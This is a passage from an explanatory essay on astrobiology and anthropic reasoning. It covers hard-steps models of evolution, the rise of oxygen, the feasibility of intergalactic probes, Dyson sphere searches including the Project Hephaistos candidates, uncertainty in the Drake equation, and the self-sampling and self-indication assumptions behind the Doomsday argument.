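The odds also depend on how many hard steps came after life began. Kipping's model treats the whole path from the first life to intelligence as one random event. If that path contained four hard steps and the origin of life was also hard, the window would hold five random events, and the first of them would probably fall near the start. The odds would then drop from 13 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. Arguments for more hard steps after life began therefore weaken the evidence that life's early start provides.

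Odds as high as 13 to 1 are modest compared with the disagreement about priors. Someone who initially thought life was a thousand times more likely to start slowly than quickly should still think a slow start about 77 times more likely. Someone who was undecided should now think life probably starts quickly wherever conditions are like those on the early Earth, although such conditions may be rare.

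Carter took up the physicist Paul Davies's suggestion that life may have begun on Mars and reached Earth on meteorites. Mars may have become habitable before Earth, which would have given life longer to begin, so its origin could still be hard. Kipping calculates that an origin on Mars would lower the odds that life starts quickly only to about 9 to 1, because Mars could have had oceans at most about 100 million years before Earth.

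This evidence does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Kipping's 2020 analysis gives odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted. If life tends to start quickly, a planet is more likely to get through the earliest stage included in *q*, but the later steps could still make *q* as small as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it may be.

### Waiting for the planet to change

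Carter wrote in 1983 that it was hard to think of any reason why observers should appear much later than evolution alone would require. Mills and colleagues reply that people who study Earth's past can easily name one. For most of its history, Earth could not have supported humans or many of our ancestors, mainly because the air contained too little oxygen. They suggest that there may be no hard steps, and that each transition may have happened fairly readily once conditions on Earth allowed it.

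Earth's air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen levels then rose but probably remained much lower than today's, and they settled near the present level only about 400 million years ago. The table compares these dates with how much oxygen different forms of life need.

| | Oxygen needed, as a share of the present level | When the air first reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
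| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | about 2.2 billion years ago, or earlier |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1% to 1% | disputed |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | 88% | about 400 million years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. By this figure, Earth has been suitable for us for only the last 9% of its history, so we appeared about 400 million years into a period that may last another billion, which is not especially late. With these numbers, dividing the time passed by the time left gives less than one hard step.

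Life and photosynthesis both began before there was much oxygen, so Mills and colleagues look to other conditions to explain their timing. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until large meteorites stopped sterilising the planet. The early seas may have been hotter than 70°C, about the upper limit for the bacteria that produce oxygen. But many climate models give much cooler seas, in which case a lack of land and fresh water might have held those bacteria back instead.

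Mills and colleagues must also explain why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. They combine the explanations that Vermeij and others have given for unique innovations with an idea from Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains, that a successful form of life can destroy the conditions it arose in. For example, life probably began without oxygen and then filled the air with it. Mills and colleagues also describe *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors captured a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago and made it part of their own cells. Biologists had long thought this had happened only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

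A lack of oxygen explains well why nothing like humans appeared two billion years ago. It explains less about the timing of complex cells, because there was enough oxygen for them from about 2.2 billion years ago, but the first firm evidence of them is from about 1.8 billion years ago. Whether it explains the timing of animals depends on how much oxygen the air held between then and the first animal fossils. Some researchers think there was already enough hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared, while others think oxygen reached the necessary level only at about that time.

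Carter had considered a version of this objection in 2007. He answered that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Bacteria released it through photosynthesis, and it could build up only as dead organisms were buried before their carbon recombined with it. He discusses the suggestion that sex sped up evolution and so produced many new kinds of organism, some of which buried more carbon. If observers could not evolve until oxygen built up, and that depended on an improbable event in biology, the delay is no reason to think that observers are common.

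Mills and colleagues accept that their account requires the rise of oxygen to have been fairly probable. They cite models in which, once photosynthesis has evolved, oxygen eventually reaches roughly its present level without another lucky event. If those models are right, the disagreement is largely about whether photosynthesis itself was hard to evolve. They also accept that a planet with a different mass or composition might gain oxygen much more slowly, or never.

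A defender of Carter could also reply that this only moves the coincidence, because if observers had to wait for oxygen, we still have to explain why oxygen took about as long as the Sun allows. I think this is less puzzling than the original coincidence. The average wait for a rare combination of mutations could be almost any length, but the cooling of a planet's interior, which may have helped to set the pace for oxygen, naturally takes billions of years. It is not very surprising that this is within a factor of two or three of a star's lifetime.

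In their 2021 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how a delay before evolutionary steps became possible would affect their estimates. In the most extreme version, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. This made short waits much more probable, but more than 60% of the probability still went to waiting times so long that intelligent life would have less than a one in 10¹² chance of evolving.

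This result does not refute Mills and colleagues. Any such calculation leaves long waits possible, because observers never see the planets where evolution failed. If oxygen determined the timing of evolution, our late appearance is not evidence for or against hard steps. Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model and have not disproved it.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

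Telescopes may soon be able to measure the gases around many rocky planets with moderate temperatures. Mills and colleagues list what astronomers should find in each case.

| Where the hard step lies | What Earth-like planets should look like |
|---|---|
| The origin of life | Hardly any show signs of life |
| Photosynthesis that produces oxygen, or the rise of oxygen | Many show signs of life, but few have much oxygen |
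| Nowhere | Life is common, with little oxygen on young planets and more on older ones |

Carter agreed that finding photosynthetic life on many planets would count decisively against his five-step and six-step scenarios, though a version with two later hard steps would remain possible. Finding that any of the transitions happened independently twice on Earth would rule out extremely long waits for that transition. Geologists could also find out whether animals appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them or only after a long delay that a lack of oxygen could not explain.

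Laboratory work could help too. Biologists don't yet understand how the first living things copied their genes accurately enough to evolve the machinery for accurate copying. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that, for some puzzles of this kind, any solution will require an extremely improbable event. If chemists found an easy route to life, and biologists an easy route to complex cells, the team would have to give up its claim that these steps are hard.

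Red dwarf stars provide another test. A typical one lasts about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. With three hard steps, a planet that stayed suitable for all that time would have 200³, or 8 million, times Earth's chance of producing observers. It would then be strange to find ourselves orbiting a star like the Sun, unless something prevents observers from arising later, as in some models of expanding civilisations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets of red dwarfs are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than Earth is. If there are no hard steps, the extra time makes little difference, and these planets need not be so much less suitable.

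Oxygen in a planet's air could show that photosynthesis evolved there, but bacteria can produce oxygen without ever giving rise to complex cells or brains. Astronomers would need to look for technology to find out whether the last evolutionary steps are hard. If none of the steps is hard, Mills and colleagues expect technology to be common on planets that are old enough.

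## What the absence of visible civilisations says about their number

Astronomers have looked for technology around other stars and in other galaxies, and they have confirmed none. Hanson's inference from this silence depends on several premises:

1. Spreading to other stars or galaxies is physically feasible.
2. Some of the civilisations able to spread would do so.
3. They would have reached us by now, or we could see what they had built.
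4. Nothing has reached us, and we see nothing.
5. So expanding civilisations are rare in the part of the past that we can observe.

We see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, so the conclusion doesn't cover anything that has happened there since.

### What it would cost to spread

The most ambitious case for the first premise comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task that people do. Their plan for settling other galaxies has three stages:

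1. Robots take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power further mining, so a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels finishes in about 31 years.
2. The swarm powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes straight at other galaxies.
3. Each probe brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid and uses the material there to build more probes, which spread through the galaxy.

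The table gives their figures for three kinds of braking rocket. The part that lands and copies itself, the *replicator*, weighs 30 grams in the main design.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Bright galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
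| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time the swarm needs to power all the launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The argument doesn't depend much on miniaturisation. Nobody has built a 30-gram machine that can turn an asteroid into a factory, though Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn builds an oak tree, which makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the replicator's mass, 500 tonnes, comes from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Even with a replicator that heavy, powering the launches takes thousands of years, which is very little time compared with the age of the galaxy.

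Braking is a more serious problem, because the fuel needed grows exponentially as rockets become less efficient. A fission probe must start with about a million times the mass it delivers. If its engine were half as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, its launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to more than 9,000. They also assume that the rocket gradually consumes its own structure as fuel until only the replicator remains, but a uranium reactor can't run on a few grams of uranium. A magnetic sail, which slows a probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid these problems, but Armstrong and Sandberg left it out to keep the design conservative.

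They consider dust the other weak point. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. On their estimate of how much dust there is, about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the most distant targets. Ten times as much dust would raise that number to about 700 trillion, and they say it would make travel beyond our local group of galaxies problematic. But by their formula, 31 probes would be enough for a galaxy 1.3 billion light years away, even with that much dust.

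Settling only the Milky Way would be far easier. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that much slower ships could do it in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. The first premise is therefore fairly secure for our galaxy and less so for others. If travel between galaxies is possible, probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. Probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million.

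### Whether anyone would go

Hanson gives reasons to expect some people to leave, and Armstrong and Sandberg add motives that don't require anyone to want more territory. An oppressed group might flee, and its rulers might send probes everywhere first to prevent this. A civilisation might also occupy other galaxies to stop a rival from using them against it.

If civilisations decide independently whether to spread, a tendency to stay home is a poor explanation for why we see none. If 100 civilisations each had a 90% chance of never spreading, the chance that none of them would spread is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

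A shared obstacle, by contrast, could stop all of them. Interstellar machines might be much harder to keep working than they look. Wilman and colleagues discuss another possibility, that growing energy use causes climate problems within a few centuries, before a civilisation can leave its planet. The first civilisation to spread could also be the obstacle, if its probes stopped later ones from following. Differences in taste therefore don't undermine the second premise, but a shared obstacle could.

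### Why a large civilisation would glow

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that surround their star with structures to capture its light. Astronomers call such a structure a *Dyson sphere*, though a swarm of separate collectors is more realistic than a solid shell.

A Dyson sphere would have to give off heat. Computers and factories turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and a structure that kept this heat would get hotter until it radiated energy as fast as it absorbed it. For a complete sphere of radius *R* around a star of power *L*, the balance is

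4π*R*² × σ*T*⁴ = *L*,

where *T* is the temperature of the outer surface and σ is a physical constant. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 390 kelvin, or 120°C. At twice that distance, it would be about 280 kelvin, close to room temperature. The Sun's own surface is about 5,800 kelvin and shines mostly in visible light, while objects at a few hundred kelvin shine in the infrared. A star inside a Dyson sphere would therefore look faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

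The rule has exceptions, because energy that leaves in a laser beam or goes into launching probes doesn't warm the structure. A swarm that caught only 1% of the starlight would be hard to notice. The main practical difficulty is that ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared.

### The searches for waste heat

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) reports that searches with two early infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no Dyson spheres. Later searches covered many more stars, as well as whole galaxies.

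The largest search of galaxies, the G-HAT survey (Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and others, 2015), examined about 100,000 galaxies for the waste heat of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that none of the galaxies had a civilisation using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a small number were consistent with more than 50%. This is good evidence that no civilisation had enclosed nearly every star in any of those galaxies, but one using 10% of the light could have gone unnoticed.

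Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024, its astronomers compared visible and infrared measurements of about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or almost 1,000 light years. They looked for stars that gave off too much infrared light but showed no sign of being young, because dust around young stars often produces the same excess. The seven stars that passed, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs. Their infrared light matched what would be expected from structures at 100 to 275 kelvin that absorbed between 7% and 17% of the starlight. The team later studied three weaker candidates, H, I and J. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined all ten more closely and found that the stars themselves looked like ordinary red dwarfs.

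The extra infrared light seems to come from galaxies behind the stars. The WISE satellite, which measured it, blurs its longest wavelengths over about 12 arcseconds, so a star and a galaxy within that distance can look like one object. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, although the candidates are red dwarfs, which rarely produce detectable radio waves. Their follow-up, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), traced the source near G to a galaxy with an active black hole, about five arcseconds from the star. It is probably a *hot dust-obscured galaxy*, which is faint in visible light but bright at the wavelengths where the candidates had stood out. The astronomer Andrew Blain had estimated that these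 galaxies are common enough to explain all seven original candidates. This explanation requires an alignment for only about one star in 700,000.

The sharpest images come from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, D's star contributes only about 2% of the light, and the galaxy supplies the rest. A Dyson sphere as warm as the one proposed would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

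The table also draws on *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), a study of older images.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images show a galaxy beside each star |
| G | sharp radio images show an active galaxy beside the star |
| B, C | strong, from a radio source near B and a faint infrared object beside C |
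| A | suggestive, from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | marginal |
| I | none so far |

Candidate D had also shown no obvious sign of a background galaxy in the older images, so the lack of such a sign for candidate I means little. Astronomers can settle such cases by studying the spectrum. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) predicts that a real Dyson sphere would have a smooth infrared spectrum, without the marks of silicate dust. The Webb telescope should be able to detect complete spheres around white dwarfs and red dwarfs within about 100 parsecs.

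### How much of the sky this covers

The 5 million stars are between one in 20,000 and one in 80,000 of those in the Milky Way, and the 100,000 galaxies are about one in 4 million of those in the observable universe. If three in every 5 million stars had a Dyson sphere, a random sample of 5 million would still have a 5% chance of containing none. So even if a search could detect every Dyson sphere in its sample and found none, the Milky Way could still have 60,000 to 240,000 of them. Similarly, even if no civilisation uses nearly all the starlight in any of the 100,000 galaxies, civilisations could be doing so in about 12 million others.

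The real limits are weaker because the searches can miss things. Before the 2024 search, the Hephaistos team had used a larger set of stars to estimate how common Dyson spheres could be. Zackrisson and colleagues call those limits relatively weak, except for spheres that cover almost all of a star, because dust can imitate spheres that cover less. The new images have removed two candidates but have not made the limits much stronger.

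A small sample matters less in a search for civilisations that spread, because one that had enclosed most of the Milky Way's stars would show up even among the nearest thousand.

### Whether we should have expected anyone

The silence puzzles people who expected the galaxy to be full of civilisations, often because of the *Drake equation*. The equation multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, the share of those that develop detectable technology, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. The result, *N*, is the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way today. Published estimates of *N* range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

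Sandberg and colleagues argue that much of the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a galaxy has 10 billion habitable planets and only two factors are uncertain: the share of planets on which life starts, and the share of those that develop a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be 1, one in 100,000 or one in 10 billion, which gives nine equally likely combinations.

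| Expected civilisations | Combinations out of nine | Chance that the galaxy has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 2 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 2 | almost 100% |
| 0.0000000001 | 1 | almost 100% |

The average value of each factor is about a third. Multiplying the averages gives 10 billion × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 1.1 billion civilisations. If we treated that number as certain, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But the table gives a 46% chance that the galaxy has no civilisation. The average of 1.1 billion is correct, but it comes almost entirely from the one combination in nine where both steps are easy.

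The uncertainty need not be so extreme. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars, and a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that there are none. Taking the uncertainty into account raises that chance to 21%.

They then estimated the real uncertainty in two ways. First, they repeatedly picked a published estimate for each factor at random and multiplied the estimates together. The average *N* was 53 million, but there was a 30% chance that *N* was below one, which they treat as being alone in the galaxy, and a 10% chance that it was small enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

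Their second estimate used their own ranges for the factors. They gave the rate at which life starts an enormous range, because life may need a rare combination of molecules to form by chance, and nobody knows how large that combination must be. The average *N* was 27 million, while the median was 0.32. The estimate gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before counting as evidence that we have seen no one. The table shows how different observations would change these figures.

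| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in G-HAT | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and, if they are, a 1% chance that a given civilisation becomes one. The last row matters most, but it assumes that we would have noticed settlers. If we instead assumed a 50% chance that we would have missed them whatever they did, the 99.6% would fall to roughly two-thirds and the 85% to just over half.

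Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence of visible civilisations is mainly evidence that life is rare. In their model, this observation lowers the median estimate of how often life starts by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but at most halves the median estimate of how long civilisations last. An observation most affects the factor that was most uncertain beforehand, which in their model is the origin of life.

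### How much the width of the prior decides

One criticism is that these results come from the width of the prior for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that this factor alone can produce their result. When they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they still found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

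Their prior for the number of times life starts on a planet is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, centred on once per planet with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The next table uses the same centre with narrower curves. It assumes 10¹¹ habitable planets in the galaxy and 10²² in the observable universe, and gives the probability that the expected number of times life starts is below one in each.

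| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Galaxy | Observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 33% |
| 20 | 29% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.0005% |

So a chemist confident that the true rate was within about ten orders of magnitude of once per planet would have little reason to think life is that rare. Sandberg and colleagues chose the width of their distribution partly by considering how long a protein would take to fold if it tried shapes at random, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones guided towards the right shape. The first living things had no such help from evolution, but chemistry might have guided their formation in some other way. The calculation shows how difficult an unguided search could be, but nobody knows whether life had to begin with one.

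A narrow prior needs a justification too. Treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 90% chance that life starts on more than a tenth of suitable planets, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Spiegel and Turner prefer to give each power of ten equal weight, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did for waiting times. Without a lower limit, however, this prior alone can determine the answer. The physicist Max Tegmark gave equal weight to each power of ten in the average distance between civilisations. Only six powers of ten separate the size of our galaxy from the size of the observable universe, and infinitely many lie beyond, so he concluded that two civilisations are unlikely to arise in the same observable universe.

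The inference also depends on which factors get wide priors. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) points out that if intelligence might be extremely improbable, so might the step from intelligence to interstellar travel. In that case, the absence of travellers would be weak evidence of how common intelligence is. Sandberg and colleagues let the share of intelligent species that become detectable vary only between 1% and 100%, and accept that their conclusion about life could change if this factor were radically uncertain.

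They also treat the factors as independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel examined this assumption in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015). If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, finding life elsewhere lowers the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours will become visible across the universe, but it raises that chance if the factors all rise and fall together.

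The 52% and 38% therefore don't measure how empty the universe is. But the argument does succeed against anyone who thinks the silence needs a special explanation, because they must first justify being confident that life and intelligence arise easily.

### Civilisations we would not have noticed

Astronomers with present instruments could detect the ordinary radio leakage of a civilisation like ours up to about 59 light years away. Only a few thousand stars are that close. If one star in a million had such a civilisation, the Milky Way would contain between 100,000 and 400,000 of them, but the chance that none was within range would still be above 99%.

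Even an expanding civilisation could be hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg think one could spread through the Milky Way with power from a single enclosed star, or from small collectors on planets in a dozen systems. If it wanted only to stop others from expanding, it would have no reason to build anything larger. A civilisation spreading at almost the speed of light would also arrive soon after the first light from its expansion.

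No one has thoroughly searched the Solar System for probes either. Ellery suggests that self-copying probes might have used the Moon as a base, and that their nuclear reactors would have left unusual proportions of certain elements and isotopes there. Small traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from natural damage. We can be fairly confident that nobody has taken the Solar System apart, but much less confident that nothing has ever visited it.

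The evidence is strongest against conspicuous civilisations that began spreading long ago in our galaxy, and it weakens with distance. Even within our galaxy, it limits the number of conspicuous expanders but not *q*, so the galaxy could contain thousands of civilisations that never spread.

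## How to reason from the fact that we exist

A galaxy with thousands of quiet civilisations would look much the same through our telescopes as one with only ours. But the two contain different numbers of observers, so the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions disagree about which is more likely. Which assumption we choose also affects what we should expect of the future, because the same reasoning applies to people and machines that don't exist yet.

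### Two rules

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were picked at random from all the actual observers in some group, called the *reference class*. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) illustrates it with a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the prisoners can't see which colour theirs is. Under SSA, each prisoner has a 90% chance of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, 90 of them win. This is true however the prisoners came to be in their cells, so SSA doesn't require that anything actually picked us at random.

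Bostrom's main reason for wanting a rule like SSA comes from cosmology. In a large enough universe, matter will sometimes form a brain by chance, and such brains could have any experience. Some will seem to remember measuring the radiation left over from the Big Bang and finding a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, whatever the true temperature is. A theory that puts the true temperature at 3.1 kelvin therefore also implies that somebody observes 2.7. Without a further rule, our measurement of 2.7 could not count against that theory. With SSA it can, because the theory implies that almost all observers find 3.1, which makes our measurement unlikely.

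Under the current form of the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all *possible* observers, with more weight on those who are more likely to exist. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that Bostrom used the name for only part of this rule, so it can have different meanings in older and newer papers.

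Both rules multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by something:

- SSA: prior probability × the *share* of the reference class that is in our situation
- SIA: prior probability × the *number* of observers in our situation

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world holds one civilisation or a million, numbered from 1, and each civilisation counts as one observer. At first we know only that we exist. SSA weights each world by the share of its observers who are in our situation, which is 100% in both, so the odds stay even. SIA weights each world by the number of such observers, so it favours the crowded world by a million to one. Then we learn that our civilisation is number 1. The share of civilisations with that number is 100% in the small world and one in a million in the crowded one, so SSA now favours the small world by a million to one. Each world has exactly one civilisation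 with that number, so SIA returns to even odds.

| | Knowing only that we exist | After learning that we are number 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | even odds | a million to one for the small world |
| SIA | a million to one for the crowded world | even odds |

The same arithmetic applies to *q*, the chance that a habitable planet yields a technological civilisation. In the earlier example of 10²⁰ habitable planets, a *q* of 10⁻¹⁸ gave 100 civilisations on average and a *q* of 10⁻²⁴ gave 0.0001. SIA favours the higher value by a million to one. Under SSA, our existence is evidence about *q* only if there might have been no civilisations. If those planets were all that existed, the lower value would make it 99.99% likely that no civilisation arose, so our existence would favour the higher value by about 10,000 to one. If the universe extends much further and has, say, 10³⁰ habitable planets, both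 values make it almost certain that civilisations exist somewhere, so our existence doesn't change the odds.

### Who counts as an observer

The reference class affects SSA's answer whenever the hypotheses differ on how many observers there are. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine creates a person in Room 1 and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine also puts something in Room 2. You find that you are the person in Room 1. If the thing in Room 2 would be a second person, SSA gives heads a probability of one in three, because you would have had only an even chance of being in Room 1 if the coin had landed heads. If it would be a rock, the probability stays at one half, because you could not have been a rock. If it would be a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, nobody knows which answer is right.

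A class can also be too narrow. If yours contained only people born on the same day as you or later, you would be among its first members, and SSA would give you strong reason to expect few more. The philosopher John Leslie thought that a low enough prior for imminent extinction would prevent such absurd results, leaving people free to choose their class. Bostrom replies that the same prior gives conflicting answers for different classes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction before 2100 at 25% could place themselves among all humans, or among all humans who know that Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA. The second group began only in 1953, so if the future is long, that person comes proportionally much earlier in it than among all humans, and SSA counts more heavily against a long future.

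SIA avoids this problem because its formula has no reference class. It only requires counting everyone who, for all you know, might be you.

### The Doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, who also proposed the hard-steps model, devised the best-known argument from SSA, and Leslie developed it at length. It starts with two urns, one with ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other with a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a coin to choose an urn, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the other, so you should be 99.999% sure that you chose the ten-ball urn.

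The Doomsday argument treats people as numbered balls. Bostrom considers two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion or 200 trillion, and supposes that other evidence makes the smaller number only 5% likely. He puts our own birth rank, our place in the order of all human births, at about 60 billion. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, which favours the first by a thousand to one:

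odds of the smaller number = (5 / 95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1.

The probability of the smaller number rises from 5% to 98%. Sandberg uses a rank of about 100 billion, which would give the same result because both hypotheses include a person with that rank.

A Stone Age philosopher would have been badly wrong to reason this way, but a few early failures don't refute the method. If every human who ever lived guessed that they were in the middle 90% of all births, only 10% of them would be wrong. The result also depends on the prior. Anyone who initially gave the smaller number a one in a million chance should raise that to only one in a thousand. The astrophysicist Richard Gott left the prior out of his version, which put the chance that humans will settle the galaxy at no more than one in a billion. Bostrom compares leaving it out to predicting Stonehenge's future from its age alone when you belong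 to a gang that plans to blow it up tonight.

Even if the argument works, it need not mean extinction. Humanity could last for a very long time with a small population, or our descendants could become so different that they no longer belong to our reference class. If the class includes aliens, the argument also applies to other species. It then suggests that few civilisations go on to have enormous populations, but gives us no reason to think that there are few civilisations. Of the three quantities at the start, it bears on *a*, the chance that a civilisation produces an expanding optimiser, and hardly at all on *q*.

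SIA cancels the Doomsday argument exactly. The larger population contains a thousand times as many people, so SIA first favours it by a thousand to one. Learning our birth rank then removes this advantage, and the probability of the smaller population goes back to 5%. According to Bostrom, the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks was the first to raise an objection of this kind, in 1992.

SSA leads to even stranger results if the deciding event is still to come. Suppose civilisation number 1 already exists, and the other 999,999 will be created only if a future toss of a fair coin lands tails. If civilisation number 1 includes the others in its reference class, SSA implies that it should put the odds of heads at a million to one in favour.

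Bostrom considers results like this a reason to revise SSA. Under his revised rule, observers should reason as if their present *observer-moment*, a short stretch of an observer's life, were a random member of a reference class of such moments. A man without memory who spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another should therefore think he is twice as likely to be in the first. Bostrom also allows different moments to have different reference classes. Civilisation number 1 could then exclude from its class the civilisations that know they have other numbers, and its odds would stay even. This blocks the Doomsday argument without SIA, but Bostrom accepts that the choice of class is partly subjective. Two people with the same evidence could therefore disagree about the argument without either making a mistake.

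### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is another of Bostrom's stories. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which fit all the evidence equally well. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

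If they ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the first theory by a million to one, a follower of SIA would still prefer the second by a million to one. Comparing a finite universe with an infinite one is worse still, because SIA gives the infinite one a probability of 1 before anyone has made any observations. Bostrom therefore rejects SIA. He argues that SIA would be reasonable if a messenger had picked you from a list of possible people and checked whether you existed, because you would then learn something from hearing that you did. Our situation is different because nobody can ever find out that they don't exist.

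The case for SIA is easiest to see in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she knows all this but doesn't know what day it is. SSA gives heads a probability of one half, and people who accept this answer are called *halfers*. SIA gives one third, the answer *thirders* accept, because Beauty could be waking on any of three occasions and only one of them follows heads.

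| Probability of heads | Beauty doesn't know the day | Beauty learns that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Halfers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the researchers repeated the experiment a thousand times, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. A guess of "tails" would be right in two-thirds of the awakenings but in only half of the experiments. Choosing between the rules therefore partly means choosing whether to count observers or worlds.

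Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, attacks the Doomsday argument by comparing learning one's birth rank to learning that it is Monday in the Sleeping Beauty problem. He objects that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already reflect our place in history. When we put the chance of early extinction at 5%, for example, we are thinking about the weapons and diseases of our own time. The Doomsday argument treats this 5% as the estimate of someone who doesn't know when they live, and then adjusts it for the date. In the version published in 2007, Dieks argues that forgetting the date should change our estimates drastically and that learning it again would only change them back.

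With Bostrom's numbers, both sides can agree that learning the date favours the smaller population by a thousand to one. They disagree about whether 5% is the right probability for the smaller population before or after learning the date. If it is right before, learning the date raises the probability to 98%. If it is right after, someone who has forgotten the date should assign a probability of about 0.005%, which learning the date raises to 5%. Dieks's view seems right for estimates based on present dangers, such as the chance of a nuclear war in the coming century. It is less convincing for hypotheses that would fix the length of human history from the beginning, such as a claim about how long intelligent species usually last. According to Dieks, thirders should reject the Doomsday argument, while halfers are committed to it and are wrong.

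### Choosing a policy

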